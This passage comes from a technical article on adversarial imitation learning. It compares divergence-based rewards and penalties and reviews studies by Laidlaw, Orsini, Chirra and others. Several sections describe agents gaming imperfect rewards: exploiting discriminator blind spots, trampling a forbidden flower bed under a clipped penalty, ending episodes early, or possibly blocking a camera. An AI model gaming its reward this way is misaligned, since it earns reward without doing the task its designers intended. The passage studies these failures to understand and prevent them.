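It subtracts g² because any gain on the proxy requires some divergence, and that part of the divergence can't also lower the true reward. Both bounds become positive at the same g, so they guarantee improvement in the same cases, but the newer one usually guarantees a larger gain. At g = 0.25 in the example above, it guarantees 0.084 instead of 0.075. Both bounds hold only if the policy avoids places the base policy never visits. Liu and colleagues show that the worst-case reward there has no lower limit, because the correlation doesn't cover those places.

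KL has no bound of this kind that depends only on σ, because it penalises large departures too weakly. If the policy visits a state-action pair 1,000 times as often as the base policy does, the reverse KL penalty at that pair is log 1,000, or about 6.9, while the swapped chi-squared penalty is 999. The policy can therefore make a very rare and harmful action much more common while keeping its KL divergence low.

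Laidlaw and colleagues tested each penalty with five seeds. The table gives the median true reward in four of their environments (in thousands for traffic and glucose), where higher is better. A penalty on actions compares only the choices in each state, while a penalty on occupancy also compares which states the agent reaches.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic control | Glucose control | Watering gridworld |
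|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.3 | −72.6 | 5.9 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599 | 2.4 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.2 | −73.4 | 6.3 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.7 | −48.9 | 6.9 |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.2 | −47.6 | 9.2 |

Having any penalty at all made the largest difference. In the glucose test, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step stayed close to it in its actions, but over time the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range, which shows why it matters to compare states. Replacing KL with chi-squared on occupancy helped in all four environments, but the gain was large only in the gridworld. When the penalty compared only states, KL did better in traffic and pandemic control. In a fifth test, with a language model, chi-squared scored 16.9 and KL 16.8, against 16.4 for the base policy.

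These scores use the best penalty weight for each method, which the researchers could pick only because they knew the true reward. They report that chi-squared also worked over a wider range of weights, which may matter more in practice than the small score differences at the best weights.

The argument applies only partly to imitation. In Laidlaw and colleagues' setting, the proxy reward pulls the agent away from the base policy, and the divergence limits how far it strays. An imitation learner has no such reward, so the divergence alone has to guide it towards the expert. They can also sample as much data as they want from the base policy, while an imitation learner often has only a few recordings of the expert.

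The direction of chi-squared matters too. The reward derived earlier, u² − 1, comes from the version that divides by the policy's occupancy, and it is nearly the same for a rare expert mistake as for something the expert never does. For the swapped version, the formula u f′(u) − f(u) gives a reward of 1 − 2/u, which is −19 at u = 0.1 and −1,999 at u = 0.001, compared with −3.3 and −7.9 for reverse KL. These penalties strongly deter a policy that already behaves much like the expert.

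An untrained policy, however, spends most of its time where u is close to zero, so its rewards would be enormous penalties, and small errors in the discriminator would change them by hundreds. Even with an offset that makes the reward zero at a match, the average reward would be minus twice the divergence, so an agent that could end its episodes would have a strong reason to do so. A designer could avoid much of this by starting from a cloned policy and using swapped chi-squared to keep it close to the expert during further training.

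## What can a policy exploit in an imperfect discriminator?

The guarantees for each reward assume that the discriminator estimates the density ratio u exactly. In practice its training and data are limited, so the reward differs from the theoretical one. Reinforcement learning then steers the agent towards behaviour whose reward is higher than the exact ratio would give. How much the agent gains from this depends on the reward formula, whether the discriminator keeps training, and which features it uses to tell agent from expert.

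### Where the errors come from

A discriminator trained on few demonstrations can memorise the expert's examples instead of learning what they have in common. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, argue that this leaves narrow peaks in the reward around the recorded state-action pairs. They consider these peaks the main source of training problems in off-policy methods, which reuse old data. An agent that does the task as well as the expert, but with slightly different states or actions, may earn almost no reward.

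In regions that neither the expert nor the agent has visited, the ratio u is zero divided by zero, and the discriminator's output is whatever the network extrapolates. Arenz and Neumann point out that the ratio is especially hard to estimate in these regions. An agent that is still exploring enters them often, and may find one where the output is far too high.

Reusing old data adds another error. To reduce the practice a policy needs, many programs keep past steps in a replay buffer and train the discriminator on the whole buffer, so it compares the expert with a mixture of old policies instead of the current one alone. Suppose the robot at the obstacle used to steer left in every run and now always steers right, and 10% of the buffer shows the new behaviour. The expert steers right half the time, so the true u for steering right is 0.5, but the discriminator estimates 5. The reverse-KL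 reward is then 1.61 instead of −0.69, which encourages the robot to keep steering right when it already does so too often. This continues until the buffer is half left and half right, when it matches the expert even though each policy that filled it always steered the same way.

Reward errors also add up over time. Blondé and colleagues show that the estimated value of an action includes the reward errors of all later steps, as well as the value function's own errors. If the reward for some behaviour is too high by 0.1 at every step, its value is too high by 10 when γ = 0.99. Independent random errors of the same size mostly cancel, leaving an error of about 0.7, so a consistent error is much easier to exploit than noise. They also tried to stabilise the values by rescaling returns with running averages. This never helped, and it made results significantly worse on two simulated robots,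 probably because the averages included outdated rewards.

### What a forbidden step costs

Reverse KL's infinite penalty for a step the expert would never take becomes finite in code, where its size depends on numbers that programmers choose to avoid numerical errors. Ghasemipour and colleagues cap the penalty at 10 by clipping. Blondé and colleagues add a tiny constant to D inside the logarithm, which has a similar effect. With a constant of 10⁻⁸, for example, the reward log D can't fall below −18.4.

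Suppose a garden has two paths, each 100 steps long, and an expert takes them equally often. The robot can't open the gate to the right path, but it can reach that path with one step across a flower bed, where the expert never steps. Exact reverse KL is infinite for any policy that crosses the bed, so the best policy always goes left, with a divergence of about 0.69.

With log u clipped at −10, crossing the bed costs 10 once per run. The robot gains by going right more often until both paths earn the same undiscounted return. If p is the share of runs on the right, this happens when

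100 log(0.5/p) − 10 = 100 log(0.5/(1 − p)),

which gives p = 47.5%. The robot therefore tramples the flower bed in almost half of its runs. Retraining doesn't correct this, because the discriminator already gives the bed the lowest score it can. The clipped divergence is only about 0.05, so the program reports a close match. Getting the share of runs across the bed down to 1% would require clipping log u at about −460.

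### How much a blind spot pays

The next table shows how different rewards respond when the discriminator is wrong about a single pair. The middle column shows how much more reward the agent gets at a blind spot, a pair that the expert never visits but where D = 0.99, than at a pair with u = 1. The last column shows how the reward changes when the discriminator outputs D = 0.01 instead of the correct 0.5.

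| Reward | D wrongly 0.99 | D wrongly 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| u² − 1 (chi-squared) | +9,800 | −1.00 |
| u (forward KL) | +98 | −0.99 |
| log u (reverse KL) | +4.60 | −4.60 |
| −log(1 − D) (Jensen–Shannon) | +3.91 | −0.68 |
| log D (softened reverse KL) | +0.68 | −3.91 |
| 2(u − 1)/(u + 1) (bounded, from *LS-IQ*) | +1.96 | −1.96 |
| 1 − 2/u (swapped chi-squared) | +1.98 | −196 |
| −u log u (FAIRL) | −455 | +0.05 |

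A classifier network normally estimates log u and then converts it to a probability. An error in log u carries over unchanged to the reverse-KL reward, but the forward-KL and chi-squared rewards magnify it exponentially. Even errors in log u that average zero make the forward-KL reward too high on average, by 65% if they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The Jensen–Shannon reward is sensitive to errors mainly where u is large, and the log D reward mainly where u is small. The bounded reward limits errors in both directions.

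Under forward KL, a single step in the blind spot makes up for 98 steps of completely wrong behaviour, because each wrong step loses only 1. Under Jensen–Shannon it makes up for five, and under reverse KL with log u clipped at −10, not even one. But if the agent can stay in the blind spot, even a small gain at each step adds up, and a bounded reward no longer protects against exploitation.

Rewards that give little for exploiting a blind spot can also penalise good steps heavily. Swapped chi-squared subtracts 196 when the discriminator wrongly rejects a good step, and a discriminator that has memorised a few demonstrations will reject many good steps.

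### Passing exploitation and frozen rewards

The next discriminator update usually corrects a blind spot, but a large replay buffer slows the correction because the agent's new samples are at first a tiny share of the data. The policy can keep exploiting the blind spot if the discriminator can't lower the score of those samples any further, can't distinguish them from the expert's, or is no longer being trained.

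*Diffusion Imitation from Observation* (2024) discusses the last case, starting with a diffusion model trained only on expert data. The model gives a high reward to states where it predicts added noise accurately. The paper warns that if the model stays frozen, the agent can find states that score well but look nothing like the expert's. The remedy is to keep training the model on the agent's data too, as in the adversarial loop.

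A GAIL discriminator frozen when the policy perfectly matches the expert is a poor reward for training a new agent. Its output D is 0.5 everywhere the expert goes, so the reward doesn't guide the agent to the goal. Elsewhere D is arbitrary, and wherever it exceeds 0.5, the agent gets a higher reward than it would for behaving like the expert.

Ni and colleagues designed f-IRL to produce a reward that stays useful. Their program keeps a separate network for the reward and repeats three steps:

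1. Train a policy on the current reward, with a bonus for random behaviour (an entropy bonus).
2. Train a discriminator to estimate u for the states the policy visits.
3. Adjust the reward network so that it raises the reward of trajectories that pass through states with high u.

The discriminator only measures the mismatch, and the program can discard it afterwards. In 2020, Ni and colleagues trained policies from scratch on the finished rewards, each learned from one demonstration. These policies reached 82% to 102% of the expert's return on four simulated robots. MaxEnt IRL, an older method that also learns a lasting reward, did about as well.

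Another experiment transferred learned rewards from a four-legged robot to one with two shrunken, disabled legs. A new policy trained on the f-IRL reward scored 141, compared with 146 for MaxEnt IRL, 130 for AIRL and 316 for the true reward. GAIL scored −30, but it ran its old policy on the new body, so the comparison doesn't test a frozen GAIL reward. A smaller experiment examined GAIL's discriminator directly. The agent had to spread evenly over a square room, which requires a reward that rises with distance from the starting corner. The f-IRL reward had this shape, but the GAIL and f-MAX discriminators had a different shape that would not spread the agent out.

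Arenz and Neumann get a reusable reward in another way. Their reward is log u plus the old policy's log-probability of the action. It changes during training, but once the policy matches the expert, log u is zero and the reward settles at log π_E(a|s), the action's log-probability under the expert's policy. A new policy that fully optimises this reward plus an entropy bonus matches the expert.

The bonus is essential in both methods. If the expert steers left in 80% of its runs, log π_E is −0.22 for left and −1.61 for right. A policy that maximises the reward alone always steers left, while one that also receives the bonus steers left 80% of the time. Arenz and Neumann's reward also depends on how the environment responds to actions, so it usually doesn't carry over to a different robot. Their guarantee also assumes a perfect estimate of u. A new policy starts by visiting states that the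 final policy avoided, where the estimate may be poor.

### Features that have nothing to do with the task

A discriminator can separate agent from expert perfectly and still give a useless reward. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robot arms from camera images and 100 human demonstrations per task. In one task, the arm had to lift a red block, and its score was the number of steps, out of 200 per episode, in which the task was solved. An improved version of GAIL scored about 165. With two more blocks on the table, which the arm could ignore, the score fell to about 30.

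The discriminator had memorised where the blocks lay at the start of all 100 demonstrations. Any other arrangement identified the agent, however well it lifted the red block. Two further tests support this explanation:

- When training episodes started from the same block positions as the demonstrations, the agent did much better.
- On 25 new demonstrations, the discriminator's output was below 0.5, so it classified human experts as the agent. For the demonstrations it had trained on, the output approached 1.

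The discriminator was right in the sense that no image from the agent's runs appeared in the demonstrations, so u was zero for the recorded data. But if u is zero at every step, the reward is the same at every step, and the agent can't learn the task from it. With −log(1 − D), that reward is zero. With log D clipped at −10, it would be −10 per step, and an agent that could end its episodes early would get a much higher return by doing so.

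Żołna and colleagues simulated the extreme case with a fixed reward of 1 for every expert image and 0 for every agent image. On the simple lifting task, agents still scored about half as high as with the paper's own method, presumably because the replay buffer they learned from also contained the demonstrations. With the extra blocks, agents learned almost nothing. The paper describes a failure to learn rather than a trick that earns reward, which makes sense because the arm could not change where the blocks had started. An agent that could control the irrelevant feature, for example by blocking a camera, might raise its reward without doing the task.

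The problem gets worse as the agent improves. At first the discriminator can tell the agent from the expert because the agent doesn't lift the block, but once the agent succeeds, only irrelevant differences remain. The improved GAIL therefore restarted an episode when the discriminator's score had stayed high for ten steps. This kept successes rare in the agent's data, so lifting the block still looked like expert behaviour. The discriminator no longer estimated the policy's true u, but the reward was more useful.

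The paper's own method, TRAIL, checks whether the discriminator can tell agent from expert in the first ten images of each episode, before the arm has done anything relevant. If its accuracy is at least 50%, training pushes it toward wrong answers on those images. With the extra blocks, TRAIL scored about 180. The method relies on the designer to supply images that contain no information about the task. Without random changes to the images during training, such as brightness shifts and cropping, it scored only about 10.

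*SeMAIL* (2023) reports a similar failure with moving backgrounds. When the agent's and the expert's videos had different backgrounds, the discriminator of an earlier method, V-MAIL, output almost zero for the agent, so the agent got hardly any useful signal. SeMAIL brought the output close to 0.5 by separating the robot's body from the background. That number alone doesn't prove success, since a discriminator that ignored the robot would also output 0.5.

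### Limiting the discriminator's slope

A common remedy is to limit the discriminator's slope, as Wasserstein methods do with their critics. Blondé and colleagues found that, of the options they tested, a gradient penalty gave the best results and having no limit gave the worst. They concluded that the limit was necessary for good performance in their setting, but they acknowledge that a much larger study found ordinary regularisers such as dropout often just as good.

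The limit matters partly because sharp changes in the reward become even sharper in the value function. Memarian, Hashemi and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning via Local Lipschitzness*, prove a bound on this effect. If the reward's slope is at most L, the slope of the best policy's value function is at most

√N L (1 + γC + (γC)² + …),

where N is the number of dimensions of the state and C describes how strongly the system magnifies a small disturbance from one step to the next. With the 11 dimensions of Hopper, γ = 0.99, L = 1 and C = 0.9, the limit is about 30. With C = 1 it is about 330, and with C = 1.02 the sum is infinite, so the bound guarantees nothing.

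Memarian and colleagues search for the small change in a state that most alters the discriminator's output, and penalise the size of the resulting change in output. On three simulated robots, policies trained this way handled noisy sensor readings much better than policies trained with ordinary GAIL. These results support limiting the discriminator's slope only indirectly, because the experiments measured how well the trained policies worked with noise, not whether they had exploited errors in the reward.

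Slope limits work best against blind spots close to known behaviour. If D is 0.1 at one of the agent's pairs and its slope never exceeds 1 per metre, D can't be above 0.3 within 0.2 metres of that pair. Further away, it can still be close to 1. The limit also flattens real differences, as in the staircase example, and it doesn't stop a discriminator from using irrelevant features. Żołna and colleagues tried spectral normalisation, which did slightly better than plain GAIL but still failed with the extra blocks. The discriminator needs block positions to detect whether the arm has lifted a block, so making it smoother or weaker in general doesn't make it ignore only the irrelevant blocks.

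### Least-squares and diffusion discriminators

In motion imitation, an animated character or a humanoid robot learns to move like a set of recorded movements. Many such systems train the discriminator with squared errors, with a target of +1 for recorded motion and −1 for the agent's. The best output is then d = (u − 1)/(u + 1). A common reward is 1 − ¼(d − 1)², with negative values set to zero, which equals

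1 − 1/(1 + u)².

This reward rises with u, so it passes the slope test for an f-divergence. It is 0.75 at a match and never exceeds 1, so a blind spot in the discriminator can add at most 0.25 per step. If the discriminator wrongly rejects a good step, estimating u at 1/99, that lowers the reward by 0.73. The reward is therefore much harder to exploit through estimation errors than forward KL, but it has survival bias because it is never negative. A Wasserstein critic, the other common choice, has no such upper limit.

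Diffusion discriminators replace the ordinary classifier with a model that predicts the noise added to a state-action pair or a transition. *DiffAIL* (2023) used the noise-prediction error L in the discriminator to help it generalise better beyond the demonstrations. *SD2AIL* (2025) computes D as the average of exp(−L) over several noise levels, so a pair with a small error counts as similar to the expert's. *Diffusion Imitation from Observation* compares two errors, one computed with the label "expert" and the other with the label "agent".

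*Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) uses the two-label design for robots that walk and handle objects. Its discriminator applies a sigmoid to the error under the agent label minus the error under the motion label, so this difference equals log u when the discriminator is optimal. The paper cites earlier evidence that such a discriminator overfits less and gives a more robust reward than an ordinary one. This is a reason to expect fewer false peaks, but the evidence doesn't cover agents that search a frozen reward for high scores.

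Using a diffusion model doesn't change what an optimal discriminator outputs. In *SD2AIL*, the optimal D is still 0.5 when agent and expert match, so the prediction error must be about 0.69 even on expert data, if the error is the same at every noise level. Both 2025 papers use the reward −log(1 − D), so they keep the Jensen–Shannon reward and its survival bias. The diffusion model can only change the errors the discriminator makes when data are limited.

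## What do direct comparisons of the rewards show?

Discriminator errors make some rewards too high and others too low, so we can't tell from theory alone which reward formula will train the best agent. Ghasemipour and colleagues (2019) compared rewards for forward and reverse KL. In *f-GAIL* (2020), Zhang, Li and colleagues had a program choose the divergence during training. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents with random settings. Chirra and colleagues (2025) developed a method called DAIL by using a language model to search for a new reward formula.

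| Study | Tasks | Expert data | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghasemipour and colleagues | Four simulated robots | 4, 16 or 32 runs | Separate for each reward |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues | Six control tasks | Varying numbers of runs of about 50 steps | Same network for every policy |
| Orsini and colleagues | Five simulated robots and five robot-hand tasks | 11 runs | Random settings for every reward |
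| Chirra and colleagues | Five simulated robots and three video games | 10 runs | Same settings for every reward |

All four studies score agents by the task's own reward, which the agents never see. A high score therefore shows that an agent can do the task, but not that it does so the way the expert did.

### Does the direction of KL explain the gap to cloning?

If forward KL were the reason behavioural cloning performs poorly, FAIRL, the forward-KL version of AIRL, should perform poorly too. The table shows returns averaged over three seeds, with 4 and 32 demonstrations.

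| Task | Cloning, 4 | AIRL, 4 | FAIRL, 4 | Cloning, 32 | AIRL, 32 | FAIRL, 32 | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −62 | 8,043 | 7,924 | 872 | 8,347 | 8,302 | 8,418 |
| Ant | 82 | 6,024 | 6,607 | 147 | 5,984 | 6,365 | 6,978 |
| Walker | 1,804 | 3,979 | 4,297 | 726 | 4,433 | 4,807 | 4,874 |
| Hopper | 1,435 | 3,393 | 3,379 | 2,253 | 3,425 | 3,428 | 3,460 |

Both adversarial methods did far better than cloning, which is why Ghasemipour and colleagues credit state matching. The DAgger results in the last column support their conclusion without relying on FAIRL, whose reward doesn't reliably reduce forward KL. DAgger trains a policy with the same kind of loss as cloning, but the expert supplies the right actions for states that the learner itself has reached. It did about as well as the adversarial methods, so a policy trained with forward KL between actions can still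 perform well. However, DAgger also used much more expert data. It collected 8,000 labelled states in each of 200 rounds, or 1.6 million in total, compared with about 1,600 state-action pairs in 32 demonstrations.

Cloning had only about 200 state-action pairs from four runs, because the demonstrations kept just every twentieth step. Its score on Walker fell when it got eight times as many demonstrations, so three seeds don't measure its performance precisely. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on the experimental setup, but a difference of several thousand points on Ant is too large to be noise.

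The researchers' selection of agents also favours the adversarial methods. They kept the version of each agent that had the highest true return in ten test episodes, and chose the best of 16 settings for each task and number of demonstrations. Neither step is possible in real imitation learning, where the true reward is unavailable. This selection also hides late failures. If an agent learned to run and then began exploiting the discriminator, the researchers would have kept the earlier version.

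The scores are even weaker evidence for comparing AIRL with FAIRL. The agents in the table always took their most likely action. When they sampled their actions instead, FAIRL had a clear advantage on Hopper with 32 demonstrations, scoring 3,415 against AIRL's 2,524. But FAIRL's reward was multiplied by 64 to 256 and AIRL's by 2 to 16. A larger multiplier gives the reward more weight relative to the bonus for random behaviour, so this difference may explain why FAIRL's policies lost less from sampling. Ghasemipour and colleagues also report that either method can beat the other with enough tuning.

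### Half a million agents and the effect of episode length

Orsini and colleagues took the opposite approach to tuning. They built one program with more than 50 adjustable settings, including the reward formula, four reinforcement learning algorithms and seven ways to regularise the discriminator. They first trained over 120,000 agents with random combinations of these settings, then removed the clearly poor options and trained over 250,000 more.

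Each agent's score was its average return at ten points during training, which favours agents that learn quickly. The score reported for each reward was the one that 5% of its agents exceeded. A researcher who tried 13 random settings would have about an even chance of reaching that score.

Half of the ten tasks have episodes that end when a robot falls or drops an object, so a longer episode usually means better behaviour. Without absorbing states, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other rewards on these tasks, and log D was often the worst. Adding absorbing states removed this advantage. Orsini and colleagues infer that much of this reward's earlier success came from its sign rather than from imitation.

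With absorbing states, the AIRL reward log D − log(1 − D) did best on every task with synthetic demonstrations, which are recorded from a trained agent. The reward log D was only slightly behind, while −log(1 − D) did worse than both on Humanoid and on a task in which a robot hand turns a pen. The two better rewards fall steeply as u approaches zero, but −log(1 − D) barely changes there. Penalising behaviour the expert never shows may help when the expert is consistent.

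This result concerns only AIRL's reward formula, not the whole method. The original AIRL also builds the policy's action probabilities into the discriminator, which made performance significantly worse, mainly because it worked poorly with one of the algorithms that reuse old data.

### Human demonstrations change the ranking

The reward −log(1 − D) instead did best on the two tasks with human demonstrations, opening a door and hammering a nail. The AIRL reward was better with synthetic demonstrations of the same two tasks.

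Orsini and colleagues suspect that the bounded Jensen–Shannon divergence helps because an agent can't match the human demonstrators exactly. The demonstrators decided when a task was finished, and some took more than 200 steps, while the agents always ran for exactly 200. People may also pause to think, so the same state is usually followed by no movement and only occasionally by the action that matters. Reverse KL would heavily penalise an agent for anything the demonstrators never did, even if the agent couldn't avoid it.

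Survival bias is an unlikely explanation, because all the agents' episodes had the same length. The difference therefore probably comes from the shape of the reward, but it may not reflect better imitation. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the human demonstrators score 1, the best agents in the main sweep finished at 3.73 on the door task and 5.55 on the hammer task. The environment's reward is highest when the door is fully open, and the demonstrators sometimes stopped just before that point. Some of the hammer demonstrations may have failed. A reward that allows departures from the demonstrations could therefore lead to high scores by letting the agent outperform the demonstrators.

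Including actions in the discriminator's input usually helped with synthetic demonstrations but hurt with human ones, possibly because the agents had to make similar movements at a different speed. Two tasks are too few to recommend a divergence for human data, but they show that a ranking based on synthetic demonstrations may not hold for human ones.

### Settings that can matter more than the reward

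Rescaling each observation input to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 often changed scores much more than the choice of reward or reinforcement learning algorithm did. It improved performance on some tasks and reduced it on others, so a comparison that uses the same rescaling for every reward can favour one of them by accident.

Spectral normalisation was the best regulariser overall. Gradient penalties, dropout and weight decay were close behind, although the last two are standard in supervised learning and don't target adversarial training. Blondé and colleagues had concluded from one group of settings that limiting the discriminator's slope was necessary, but Orsini and colleagues got excellent results on the same simulated robots without any regulariser.

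They did so partly by training the discriminator very slowly. Without a regulariser, its best learning rate was 0.000001, between 100 and 300 times lower than the agent's. Orsini and colleagues suspect that such a low rate itself acts as a regulariser. This seems plausible because a slowly changing network is less likely to memorise a small set of demonstrations.

Regularisation mattered more on harder tasks and with human demonstrations, where smaller discriminators also did better. The best regulariser on the tasks with human demonstrations was PUGAIL, a training loss that assumes some of the agent's data already show good behaviour. The need for stronger regularisation suggests that human demonstrations contain more quirks for a discriminator to memorise.

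Training the discriminator on old data biases its estimate of u, but the largest replay buffers still gave the best results, so the benefit of the additional data seems to have outweighed the bias. Starting from a cloned policy helped very little on most tasks. The policy usually got worse at first because the discriminator and value function were still untrained.

### Letting a program choose the divergence

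Instead of comparing a few fixed divergences, Zhang, Li and colleagues made the divergence part of the discriminator. Their method, f-GAIL, uses one network for T and another for the conjugate f*. Training repeats three steps:

1. Adjust both networks to make the estimated divergence between expert and policy as large as possible.
2. Shift f* so that it still corresponds to a convex function f with f(1) = 0. The network's structure already guarantees that f* is convex.
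3. Train the policy on the reward f*(T).

The f-GAIL paper argues that the largest divergence gives the agent the most room to improve. It reports that f-GAIL beat all five baselines on all six tasks and learned a variety of divergences that differ from the standard ones. On Walker, f-GAIL reached 80% to 95% of the expert's return, while GAIL and a reverse-KL method reached 30% to 70%. The inputs to the learned f* on that task were less spread out than those for Jensen–Shannon or reverse KL. None of the baselines used forward KL between occupancy measures.

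The argument for choosing the largest divergence is incomplete because no divergence is the largest. If f is a valid generator, so is 10f, and its divergence is ten times as large. The size of the learned divergence must therefore depend on the network, the learning rate and the number of training steps.

Fixing the scale doesn't help, because total variation is then always the largest divergence. Suppose we scale each f so that two distributions with no overlap have a divergence of 1. Because f is convex, f(u) is at most (1 − u) f(0) below u = 1, and at most u − 1 times its limiting slope above it. Averaging these bounds over the policy's data shows that no f-divergence on this scale can exceed total variation. Yet total variation gives the agent the crudest reward. In Chirra and colleagues' tests, it scored −0.01 on HalfCheetah and 0.19 on Ant, where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the expert's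 level.

The reward's constant is arbitrary here too, so nothing in f-GAIL's objective prevents the reward from drifting towards positive or negative values. Falling ends the episode in the standard versions of four of the six tasks (CartPole, Hopper, Walker and Humanoid), so a positive drift could have helped there. Drift probably doesn't fully explain the Walker result, since the paper's GAIL reward was always positive too. f-GAIL's gains may be real, but they don't show that maximising the divergence finds the best one.

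### What a search over 200 rewards found

Chirra and colleagues left out the requirement of a valid divergence and judged each formula by the agents it trained. They started with the four known rewards −log(1 − D), log D, log D − log(1 − D) and FAIRL's. In each round, the language model GPT-4.1-mini received pairs of formulas with their scores and wrote a new formula from each pair. The researchers trained 16 agents on each new formula in SpaceInvaders, from a set of simplified Atari games called MinAtar. They kept the formulas whose agents had the lowest Wasserstein distance from the expert. The search tested 200 formulas in three hours and selected

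r = 0.5 σ(x) (tanh(x) + 1),

where x is log u and σ is the sigmoid function. On the search task, its agents had a 20% lower Wasserstein distance and a 12.5% higher return than agents trained on −log(1 − D), the best of the four starting formulas.

Since 0.5 (tanh(x) + 1) equals σ(2x), the reward is σ(x)σ(2x), or u³ / ((1 + u)(1 + u²)). The next table compares it with other rewards. Chirra and colleagues associate an x of about −2 with random behaviour, and x is 0 where the policy matches the expert.

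| Reward | x = −2 | x = −1 | x = 0 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIL | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| −log(1 − D) | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 1.31 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| FAIRL | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.00 | −2.72 |

An agent that behaves randomly earns 18% of the reward for a perfect match under −log(1 − D), but less than 1% under DAIL. DAIL's reward is always positive, so it still encourages survival, but an agent gains very little from surviving unless it also imitates. Chirra and colleagues explain DAIL's success similarly, describing the reward for near-random behaviour as noise. They also tested the two factors of DAIL's reward, σ(x) and σ(2x), separately. The full product did best, and σ(x), which gives random behaviour 24% of the reward for a match, did worst.

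The researchers then tested DAIL with 16 seeds on two other MinAtar games and five simulated robots. DAIL clearly beat all four starting formulas on the games. On the robots, its average was higher than AIRL's, but its median was slightly lower.

AIRL and log D did poorly on the games. Chirra and colleagues think this is because both methods' rewards were mostly negative, which encouraged agents to end the game early. The study used fixed-length episodes for the robots but not for the games, where fixed lengths made performance much worse. Letting episodes vary in length may therefore also have helped the more successful agents on the games.

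Another experiment tested rewards for three other divergences and a Wasserstein critic. The table gives the paper's scores for the two games and the average of its scores for the five robots. Random behaviour scores 0 and the expert scores 1. The squared Hellinger distance is an f-divergence that sums (√ρ_E − √ρ_π)².

| Method | Reward | Asterix | Breakout | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIL | σ(x)σ(2x) | 0.66 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
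| Squared Hellinger | √u − 1 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 1.02 |
| Chi-squared, swapped | 2 − 2/u | −0.03 | −0.01 | 0.68 |
| Total variation | −½ below u = 1, ½ above | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.71 |
| Wasserstein | critic's output | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

All three f-divergence rewards are negative whenever u is below 1, and all three failed completely on the games, which fits the explanation based on early endings. On the robots, whose episodes can't end early, squared Hellinger did slightly better than DAIL on average. DAIL's overall advantage over squared Hellinger therefore comes entirely from the two games, and a different constant might have removed much of it.

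DAIL's advantage over −log(1 − D) also depends on the regulariser. These are the average scores on all three games, including the one used for the search:

| Regulariser | DAIL | −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Weight decay | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.85 | 0.73 |

The score for −log(1 − D) varies by 0.53 across regularisers, while DAIL's lead with the gradient penalty used in the search is only 0.12. Spectral normalisation, the best regulariser in Orsini and colleagues' study, was by far the worst here for −log(1 − D). If each reward used its best regulariser, DAIL would lead 0.96 to 0.85.

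### DAIL does have a divergence

Chirra and colleagues say that DAIL's reward matches no valid f-divergence and therefore has no theoretical guarantees. But both σ(x) and σ(2x) rise with u, so their product does too. Since the reward formula has slope u f″(u), a reward that always rises must come from a convex f. Solving for f with f(1) = 0 gives

f(u) = u [½ arctan u + ¼ log(1 + u²) − ½ log(1 + u) + ¼ log 2 − π/8].

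The formula in the paper's appendix leads to the same conclusion, because it gives a convex generator for any reward that increases with u.

DAIL's divergence never exceeds 0.57. It is about 0.25δ if a policy spends a small share δ of its time where the expert never goes, and about 0.32δ if the policy leaves out a share δ of the expert's behaviour. For Jensen–Shannon, both figures are 0.35δ. DAIL's divergence is nearly symmetric too, with slightly more weight on missing behaviour. DAIL has the same guarantee as other f-divergence rewards, but this doesn't explain why it learns faster or scores higher.

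Chirra and colleagues' statement does hold for some other formulas they found. Three of the five top formulas from a second search on SpaceInvaders peak at a positive x and then fall. These formulas could still do well because the agents rarely reached that range. In the runs they examined, a large share of steps had x between −1 and 0, and others had x as low as about −2.

### Why FAIRL's scores conflict

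FAIRL did about as well as AIRL in 2019. But it was by far the worst of four rewards in Orsini and colleagues' first sweep, so they dropped it from the main sweep. It also did poorly on robots and games in Chirra and colleagues' tests.

Both later studies suggest that the exponential in FAIRL's reward may cause problems. In *Reparameterized Variational Divergence Minimization for Stable Imitation*, Arumugam, Dey and colleagues (2020) had similar trouble with the standard formulas for both KL divergences. Their policy gradients exploded, so their agents failed to complete training in any environment. With the standard forward-KL formula, the reward is exp(v − 1), where v is the discriminator's output, so it reaches about 180 million at v = 20. Arumugam and colleagues think Ghasemipour and colleagues avoided this problem by clipping the discriminator's output, which also limits the reward.

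Orsini and colleagues found that capping rewards helped FAIRL significantly, which supports this explanation. But it can't be the only reason for FAIRL's low scores. The first sweep chose the cap at random from seven options, one of which was no cap, so about six in seven FAIRL agents already had capped rewards. Even with the strictest cap, 0.5, the reward still falls as u rises from 0.37 to about 1.42.

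Whether the reward rises or falls with x probably matters too. FAIRL's reward falls throughout the range from x = −1 to x = 0, where many of Chirra and colleagues' agents spent much of their time, and random behaviour at x = −2 earns more than a perfect match. Those agents were trained on DAIL and −log(1 − D), so FAIRL's agents may have had different values of x.

In 2019, Ghasemipour and colleagues may have kept x below −1 by using weak gradient penalties for FAIRL, with weights from 0.01 to 0.5. Orsini and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 1 and 10, while Chirra and colleagues used 0.1 for the games and 1 for the robots. The large multipliers for FAIRL's reward are also consistent with x staying below −1. With a multiplier of 64, the highest possible reward is about 24, but the reward at x = 10 is about −14 million. An agent that often received such rewards would probably struggle to learn.

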